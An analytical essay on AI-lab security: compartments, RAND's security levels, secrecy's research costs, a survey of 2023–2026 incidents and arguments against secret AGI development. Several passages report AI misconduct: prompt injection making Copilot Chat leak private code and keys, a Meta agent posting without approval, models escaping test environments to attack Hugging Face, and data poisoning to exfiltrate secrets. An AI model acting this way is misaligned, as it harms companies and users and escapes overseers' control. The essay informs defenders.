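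| Arrangement | Chance of some leak in a year | Chance of losing everything | Average share of secrets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who know everything | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 people in 20 closed groups | 63% | Almost zero | 5% |
| 50 people who know everything | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On average, the divided company loses no more than the company of fifty, which usually loses nothing but occasionally loses everything. The divided company will probably lose something, and has about a 26% chance of leaks from two or more groups, but it almost never loses everything. Dividing the team therefore suits a company whose rivals would need most of the pieces to build a competitive model, but works poorly if any single piece could do great harm. A company with twenty dangerous models, each in its own compartment, would still have a 63% chance of losing at least one.

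The calculation assumes that nobody belongs to more than one group, which is rarely true. If ten executives and administrators can see into every group, there is a 1% chance each year that one of them leaks, and that person can give away everything. With fifty such people the chance is 5%, the same as for the small company. Ordinary staff also belong to more than one group. If every employee belongs to two, each group has 100 members, its yearly risk rises to 9.5%, and each leaker can give away the secrets of two groups.

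The secrets also have to be divided equally among the groups, and they seldom are. One group may hold half of the important secrets, and a spy who can choose where to apply will apply there. A theft from one group can also expose another group's secrets. For instance, weights stolen from one team reveal some of the training methods that another was guarding.

### Twenty experts and 44 attack routes

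Compartments are the central measure in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, and the biggest change from RAND's advice on model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the study largely on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed remotely in their own time. The experts rated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or needlessly strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

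Most participants worked in security. Only one was an expert in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The study is therefore probably more reliable on how thieves get in than on how much the defences would hinder researchers.

The study lists 44 attack routes, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six matter more for insights, mainly because people can see or hear an idea:

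- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

Looking over shoulders is often enough to obtain sensitive information. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, friendly hackers succeeded just by looking in 91% of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

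The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. These attacks need little skill because they exploit the defender's mistakes. A company can't close all 44 routes, but compartments limit what an attacker can get through any of them, which is the main argument for making compartments central to security.

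### What each level adds

RAND's five levels are cumulative. Each also assumes suitable protection for the weights, although a company may choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Some other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No division | Software that detects intruders; internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Informal need-to-know, which managers apply | Encrypted laptops; security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
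| 3 | Formal compartments with code names, membership lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Insider programme with screening of new staff and alerts for unusual behaviour; no personal devices or USB drives |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Approval for foreign travel; compulsory holidays; searches on leaving secure areas; soundproof rooms |
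| 5 | No staff shared between top compartments; separate buildings and suppliers | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels would work at an imaginary company. One team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

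At level 1 she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. Anyone who steals any employee's login can do the same. At level 2 she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader. The leader sends her a summary because she doesn't need the recipe. An attacker who takes over her account gets only the summary, but this protection depends on the leader's good judgement.

At level 3, the recipe belongs to the ALPINE compartment and Dr Chen belongs to SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. A spy who asked several compartments for material would stand out. This benefit could be large, because an employee who can already read everything has no need to make requests that might be noticed. The leak calculation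 does not include it.

At level 4, two ALPINE members have to approve the transfer. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. Her computer also tracks any document she writes from the summary and blocks her from copying it to an unapproved place. An attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't decrypt ALPINE's files. The company can also set a canary trap by giving people slightly different versions of a recipe and watching for one to appear outside the company.

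At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Two people then take it on a portable drive to a handover point, and the company wipes the drive afterwards.

This procedure is tolerable for one question with a short answer. But research tends to raise follow-up questions, and at level 5 each one would also have to go through the administrators, the researchers, the officer and the portable drive.

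Separate keys also protect only files. An ALPINE researcher can still pass on what he remembers, and compartments can only keep him from knowing SUMMIT's secrets as well. That is why many of the additions at levels 4 and 5 concern people's private lives, including a duty to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive work to people with clearance from a single country, such as cleared Americans. A company could lose many of its foreign-born researchers through this rule alone.

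### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that insiders and spies who work through people are among the main dangers. Their agreement on levels 1 and 2 is unsurprising, since these lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice.

Experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts presumably know more about what states can do, but they may underestimate how AI researchers would react to such restrictions, because they have spent their careers in organisations whose staff accept them.

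The measures that would most disrupt research were the most controversial. Experts on both sides generally agreed that the danger was real and that strict security would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company. They expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a company works at levels 4 and 5, but they don't estimate how much they would slow research.

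### Slower research

In 2025 OpenAI was using a version of this, developing important projects in "tents" that only people admitted to a project could enter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. Its reasoning model o1 was one of these projects. Unnamed insiders felt that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but nobody has published a figure for the delay. "You either had everything or nothing", one recalled, though OpenAI later began admitting more people to just the parts they needed.

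Even short waits add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If an experiment takes two days and approval takes one more, a team will run a third fewer experiments. Safety researchers may be affected more than most, because much of their work is trying to make the newest model misbehave, and companies most want to restrict access to that model.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from patents. During the Second World War the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, and it lifted most of the orders together in November 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate how much secrecy held back later invention. It compared how often later patents cited the secret patents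 and others of the same type and year.

Among firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. This suggests that secrecy delayed a generation of follow-up inventions rather than causing people to forget the originals. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960.

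Gross found no such loss of citations for contractors in the research programme. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, especially military suppliers. A company might likewise avoid much of the harm from compartments by making it easy to ask for access. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may explain why secrecy hurt them less.

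The secrecy itself seems to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only after the secrecy orders ended.

Patents are an imperfect guide to how compartments affect an AI company. A secrecy order stopped an inventor from getting a patent and often from selling the product, so some of the damage came from lost profits rather than lost knowledge. The orders also kept inventions from strangers, who probably build on an inventor's work far less than colleagues do. Compartments separate colleagues, so they could do more damage inside a laboratory than these figures suggest.

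### Repeated work and unseen faults

Compartments can make teams repeat one another's work, especially one another's failures. Knowing that a promising method doesn't work can save weeks, but a team can't learn this from another team whose results it isn't allowed to see.

Some separation may be useful, though. According to *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper, open communication helps researchers judge which ideas are promising but can lead too many of them to try the same one. Restricting communication keeps their experiments varied but leaves them less well informed. The paper's preferred solution is to share the information and have a manager assign people to different experiments, which a company with strict compartments can't fully do.

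*Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) gives a mathematical model in which closed groups can help an organisation if its success depends mainly on a few executives who can observe all of them. This is probably because the groups can't copy one another's mistakes, so the executives get more independent evidence. But neither paper includes measurements from real laboratories, and executives who can observe every group also make it easier for information to leak out of the compartments.

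Compartments can also hide a fault that people can spot only by combining information from different compartments. The physicist Richard Feynman later described an example from the Manhattan Project. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant were handling uranium in water without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed to start a chain reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos knew the danger but not how the plant stored its uranium. After one of them visited and noticed the problem, Los Alamos insisted on explaining the physics to the plant's staff, who then changed their methods.

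Los Alamos was less divided than the rest of the project. General Groves preferred strict compartments, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff discuss problems across groups and hold regular meetings. This probably helped them finish the bomb sooner, though it may also have helped the spies among them.

In an AI company, the people who choose the training data might not know what the safety team has found wrong with the model. The company could release something dangerous even if each team did its job well. An outside reviewer could catch the problem, but only with access to several compartments.

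Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would leave over such rules. Many of them expect to discuss ideas freely, publish and travel to conferences, and can easily find another job. If a company adopts level 5 and its competitors don't, it will probably lose people, who will take what they remember with them, so the rules could cause some of the leaks they were supposed to prevent.

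### People who cross compartments

Leaders need information from multiple compartments because they decide which projects get chips and staff. They can often make these decisions from results and costs without knowing the methods, but a chief scientist who has to choose between two training recipes needs to understand both.

Somebody also has to combine the compartments' work. A large training run uses one team's data, another's architecture and a third's training method, and when it goes wrong the cause could be in any of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this makes the ban on sharing staff between top compartments particularly hard to apply to AI research. Under one of their level 3 measures, the company's computers assemble the sensitive components only when a job runs and restrict access to the result afterwards. This would help a little by reducing the number of complete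 copies, but the engineers who fix a failed run will still learn a lot about how the parts fit together.

System administrators don't need to understand any of the secrets, but they often have the power to copy all of them, as Snowden did. At level 3, a company gives them that power only for the duration of a specific task. At level 4, it also sets up its computers so that an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another. This is probably the most useful part of level 4 for an AI company, since it addresses a known danger without stopping researchers from talking to each other.

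### Assistants that can read everything

AI assistants are a newer way for information to pass between compartments. A company may train a coding assistant on all its code, or let the assistant search the code to answer questions. An engineer who can't open another team's files may then see part of that team's method in the assistant's suggestions without looking for it. An attacker could ask for it deliberately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, reveal source code and access keys from private projects.

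In the worst case, any of the 1,000 employees can get any group's secrets from such an assistant, and the chance of losing everything in a year goes back up from almost zero to 63%.

An AI assistant can also weaken barriers by giving bad advice. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that the advice was faulty and led an engineer to expose a large amount of company and user data to staff who weren't supposed to see it. A person with the necessary permissions made the change, so the agent didn't have to break into anything. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

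Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban outside companies' cloud-based coding assistants from sensitive work at level 4. The ban keeps code from reaching the supplier, but it doesn't stop a company's own assistant from revealing one compartment's secrets to people in another. To prevent this, the company could let the assistant read only what the person using it may read, or run a separate assistant for each compartment. It would also have to keep sensitive documents out of the training data for any model used by people outside the compartment, because it is difficult to reliably remove information from a trained model.

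These limits make the assistant less useful. An assistant that can see all the code is best placed to notice that two teams have the same bug, or that one team has already solved the other's problem. As AI systems take over more of the research, companies will be tempted to give these systems the wide access they deny their staff.

### Strict rules for a few secrets

People who favour strict compartments can reply that only a few assets need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest choosing a level for each insight according to its value and likely attackers, rather than one level for the whole company. If 50 of 1,000 employees work under rules that slow them by 30%, the company loses only 1.5% of its working time. The loss will be larger if the other 950 often have to wait for them.

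This works well for weights, because everyone knows which files they are, but less well for ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that companies may not be able to rely on guarding a few obvious secrets, because some of the most valuable ideas are short and easy to pass on. A researcher may also discuss an idea with half the company before anyone realises how important it is, and a strict label is of little use by then.

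Labels also tend to stay on too long. Officials could lift wartime secrecy orders early, but a 1945 document described a "natural tendency" to be cautious and leave them in place. In one wartime agency's records, Gross found notes of early release for only 311 of 4,837 orders. Another agency reviewed its 1,700 orders in 1944, and officials had lifted nearly all of them by September 1945, so many had probably outlived their purpose. A 1951 law limited each order to a year unless the agency that requested it asked for a renewal.

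An AI company could do the same. Rivals often match a new method within a year, and after that the company is putting up with restrictions to protect something its competitors already know. It has less flexibility with the buildings and staff checks that the highest levels require, because these can take years to arrange. If it waits until it has a secret worth guarding at level 5, it will have to guard that secret at a lower level until they are ready.

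## Security failures at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, outsiders and employees have obtained secrets from several leading AI companies or gained access to systems that should have been closed to them. The facts are much better established in some cases than in others. A jury convicted one engineer, a second denies the charge and is awaiting trial, and xAI has sued a third. Friendly researchers carried out two of the break-ins. The material that got out was mostly conversations, documents and code, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights in any of these cases.

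### OpenAI's internal discussions, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article that relied on two unnamed people and was reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In a November 2026 story carried by NDTV, Reuters reported that the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI replied that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that any employee's account was enough to gain access.

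Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but the public didn't find out until more than a year later. The executives didn't disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better able to check that than a software company is.

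While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave some of its board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI said it disagreed with how he described its security.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal account on Google's own cloud service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The uploads were far too small to trigger a data-transfer limit meant to stop someone from copying model weights.

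Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He did not tell Google about either. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make him appear to be at work, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

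According to the original indictment, Google noticed a further upload by Ding in early December 2023, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It searched his past activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads about nineteen months after the first.

A jury took three hours to convict Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government.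 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the uploads.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for Ding's crimes (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A court has found that Ding stole the secrets, but not that he stole them for the Chinese state, although some news stories still say he did.

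### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal system after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI said that it discovered the copying in a routine review of its logs after Li resigned, and that he then admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company while the case proceeds and doesn't establish that he stole anything.

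If the allegations are true, this was an ordinary theft by someone changing jobs, with no foreign government involved. Such disputes are common in the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article carried by Mint, that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files.

### Anthropic's mistakes in spring 2026

Anthropic had three security lapses in about two months, which the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes as a cluster of blunders. In March, a misconfigured publishing system exposed information about the company's unreleased Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February, so it kept even the model's existence secret for only about a month. Later in March, the company accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming product.

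The third lapse was more serious. In April, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reached the model itself through access the company had given to an outside contractor. A limited release is supposed to keep a powerful model away from people the company hasn't chosen, but Anthropic had in effect opened it to the contractor's staff and anyone who could use their access.

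### OpenAI's shared repository and the July break-in

OpenAI employees were complaining about its security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people told Reuters. Staff took their worries to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so employees with access to the code could learn a lot about projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code.

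A shared repository helps programmers and AI coding agents work across the whole codebase. The size of OpenAI's code may also have deterred some intruders when AI agents could not yet search through it.

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, showed how easily outsiders could reach that repository. They started with a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum and, with help from Anthropic's models, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those accounts was connected to a coding agent that had access to the repository. The attack took less than 72 hours, according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026).

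The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped. They say they didn't read the source code or test how much further they could go, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much a thief could have taken. Plumb distinguishes between what a coding agent can read and what it can change or merge, so sabotaging the code might have been harder than stealing it.

OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. If OpenAI's account is correct, Hacktron's researchers still had at least one more barrier to get past to reach the most valuable material.

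The five people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, and staff who have argued with management may remember mainly the worst. But Hacktron's result doesn't depend on their accounts and is consistent with them. Other researchers reported similar problems, including bugs that let them see employees' internal messages, and said that OpenAI at first disregarded them (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*).

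Frenkel and colleagues also saw emails in which two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. Some of OpenAI's models later became an insider threat when they broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the way they got into OpenAI's research systems, partly by using credentials that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of such test environments. The company says it now does.

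OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. Its president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. In August the company reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people worked across hundreds of systems.

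The company also uses AI models to search for employees and programs with more access than they need. Removing the extra access could reduce the number of people who can reach an asset without cutting jobs or taking away access that anyone uses.

### The recorder behind the television

During a routine check on 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room (Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the *Financial Times*). OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025 (The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*). Cameras had filmed him near the room several times, although he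 wasn't authorised to attend meetings there (Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*). The company dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors say they found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Antena 3 puts the total at more than 160 hours and says at least one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government. Alfozan allegedly uploaded some of the files to Dropbox and had AI transcribe them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The FBI thinks he installed the recorder around 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. If the prosecutors are right about the recordings, most of them must be from earlier, since 160 hours of sound can't be recorded in two days, and OpenAI found the recorder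 weeks after the recording began.

He also reportedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeatedly about the company's dealings with Saudi officials and a Saudi state-backed AI company. Previously, an employee would have had to persuade colleagues to reveal this information, and one of them might have wondered why he wanted it.

Prosecutors have charged the former OpenAI engineer only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and that the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for his family (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). But in November they said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later a prosecutor told the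 court that his computer contained trade-secret material. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, since he could have had the material without stealing it.

The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said there was no "spy story" for now, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. One of them, David Rizk, said he expected most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory" (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a later date. OpenAI says it has found no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

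### Cathedral and Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. In autumn 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then used AI agents, which found a way in through business software Anthropic buys from other companies in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

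Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it more narrowly, as access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems that held some contact details and basic account records. It said that Cathedral hadn't reached source code or weights, that Anthropic's own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible (Inc. Russia).

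Cathedral sells security services to the government, so it gains from an alarming account. Anthropic had reason to prefer a calm one because it was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a weakness in how Anthropic deals with its software suppliers.

### Which measures would have helped

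The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the allegations against Li and Alfozan are true. "Ordinary controls" means measures such as fixing flaws, logging large uploads, and checking rooms, suppliers and departing staff.

| Case | Concealment | Fewer people with access | Compartments | Ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal discussions | Little | Some | A lot | Some |
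| Ding | None | Little | Some | A lot |
| Li | None | Little | Some | A lot |
| Anthropic's mistakes | Little | Some, for the contractor | Some | A lot |
| Hacktron | Little | Some | A lot | A lot |
| The recorder | None | Little | Some | A lot |
| Cathedral | Little | Little | Some | A lot |

Concealment offered little protection in these cases. Ding, Li and Alfozan already worked for the companies involved. Hacktron started from a public website and Cathedral from software that many businesses use, so neither had to find a secret project first. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed a model it meant to keep secret.

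A smaller staff would have helped only if it had excluded the people involved. Ding worked on the systems he stole from, so a smaller team might well have included him. Hacktron needed one usable account, and a company with half the staff would probably still have had one. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, but federal and California law forbid the company to refuse people jobs because of their nationality. Screening by nationality also would not have stopped a thief who was changing employers.

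Compartments seem most useful where one login gave access to a lot of information. If OpenAI had divided its discussions by project in 2023, the hacker would have seen only the projects that the stolen access covered. Compartments would have helped less against Ding, who took material he worked with, and would not have helped at all against a microphone in a room where executives discuss everything. Alfozan's questions would have been less useful to him if the assistant had withheld executives' meeting plans from an engineer.

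Ordinary controls would probably have prevented or shortened most of these failures. An alert on Ding's uploads in May 2022 could have limited the loss to a few files. But these cases overstate the value of such measures, because the people responsible were single employees, small teams and friendly researchers, and somebody noticed them or they announced themselves. None of the cases is known to be an operation by a capable intelligence service. The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral also show that AI models now let a few people do in days what might once have taken a much larger team, so basic flaws are now more dangerous to leave unfixed.

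### What the companies say they can stop

Anthropic applied a security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from states that specifically target the company. About a week before the release, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process weights.

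Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees the change covered. The amended standard left out roughly the people counted in the leak formula, whereas RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* nevertheless places the leading companies at about level 3. By February 2026 Anthropic had exceeded that level in places, for example by letting only approved programs run on some systems and capping how fast data can leave its network. It has also published a roadmap of planned improvements. The essay praises the roadmap for its openness but says it shows how much the company still has to do over roughly the next year.

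OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches or is likely to reach a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes the framework for hardly specifying what those safeguards are or when they would apply, and says that some internal models may never be tested against the threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind's equivalent policy recommended security from about RAND's level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model could do, though recommending level 4 doesn't mean that Google has reached it.

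Widmann's statement that OpenAI invests in defending itself against states is even weaker, since a company can invest heavily and fail. These standards also mainly cover models and weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still suffer most of the losses described above, including Ding's theft of chip designs.

The companies do more to prevent leaks through conversation than these standards suggest. OpenAI teaches its staff to wipe whiteboards, use screen protectors on trains and leave clothes with its logo at home. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work (Mint). Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

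### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known attempt to build advanced AI with a small team and little publicity. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion, though it reportedly had only about 20 employees and no product. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it discouraged staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and had job candidates put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering the office. The company states its goal openly and mainly conceals its methods and progress.

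No breach there is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that its approach works, because it rules out only a very high leak rate. If the company has averaged 20 people over two and a half years, that is 50 person-years. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, twenty times the rate used for a large company in the earlier examples, the chance of no leak at all would be 0.98^50, or 36%. Even at 6% a year, it would be about 5%.

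A breach might also have gone unreported. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. A small company without customers has fewer people to notify and few employees for journalists to talk to, and outside researchers have more reason to test companies with famous products. The company might not know if someone had copied its research, because it would still have the originals.

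A company without a product has no public forum or customer accounts for an intruder to start from, which is one clear advantage. It would lose that advantage by launching a product, however small its team. It presumably still buys some of its office software, as Anthropic does.

A small company also has fewer people to work on security. OpenAI put more than 250 people on its security sprint, over ten times Safe Superintelligence's reported staff. In a team of 20, most researchers probably know most of the methods, so each departure can expose more of them. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025. Nothing suggests that he took any files, but he inevitably took his knowledge with him.

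John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies on insider threats, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller AI companies he had dealt with hadn't thought about insiders at all. Safe Superintelligence has evidently considered insider threats, but its phone rule is aimed at visitors.

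## Secrecy from the public, and the risk from a project's own leaders

Most security measures depend on a project's leaders being trustworthy. Leaders decide who gets access, and the staff who look for disloyal employees report to them. A chief executive who wanted to use the project's AI for private ends wouldn't have to steal it, because the model could do the work on the company's own servers. A two-person rule does little to stop a chief executive who can dismiss both people. Secrecy from the public also makes such misuse easier, since outsiders can't object to what they don't know about.

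### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

In a 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a company that builds AGI will keep it secret for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and faster competitors. He expects that only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams will know what the newest systems can do.

In that case, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the systems were aligned, meaning they had the goals their developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak information. Kokotajlo recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere. He expects equally serious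 arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

He thinks such a group would probably get the answer wrong. Some faults in an AI system would lead it to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and even one could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions. The leaders would also want to believe that they hadn't been taking huge risks.

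If the systems turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could tell the AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who made reckless decisions in a hurry fear that they will be put on trial if they give up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

Telling the President wouldn't necessarily add a check on the project's leaders. Kokotajlo says that if they kept the White House uninformed, a whistleblower might alarm it into closing the project. But if they had already persuaded the President that the work must stay out of Chinese hands, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. If China finds out anyway, as Kokotajlo expects, secrecy would mostly keep information from the American public and the scientists who could have helped.

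Arithmetic supports his worry about the number of reviewers. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, thirty reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it and 300 have a 95% chance. This assumes that they look independently, which thirty colleagues who work for the same company and own shares in it probably don't. Extra reviewers also add much less if nobody has a duty to look, as Heartbleed showed. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's estimate that openness would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem is probably too high.

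Developers have so far involved more outsiders than Kokotajlo predicted. In 2026 OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But the agreement excludes model architectures, so Kokotajlo's prediction of a few dozen judges may be about right for questions about a new architecture.

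His argument is mainly against concealment and doesn't show that a project should have more staff. A secret company with 5,000 employees in strict compartments could easily leave a crucial safety question to six of them.

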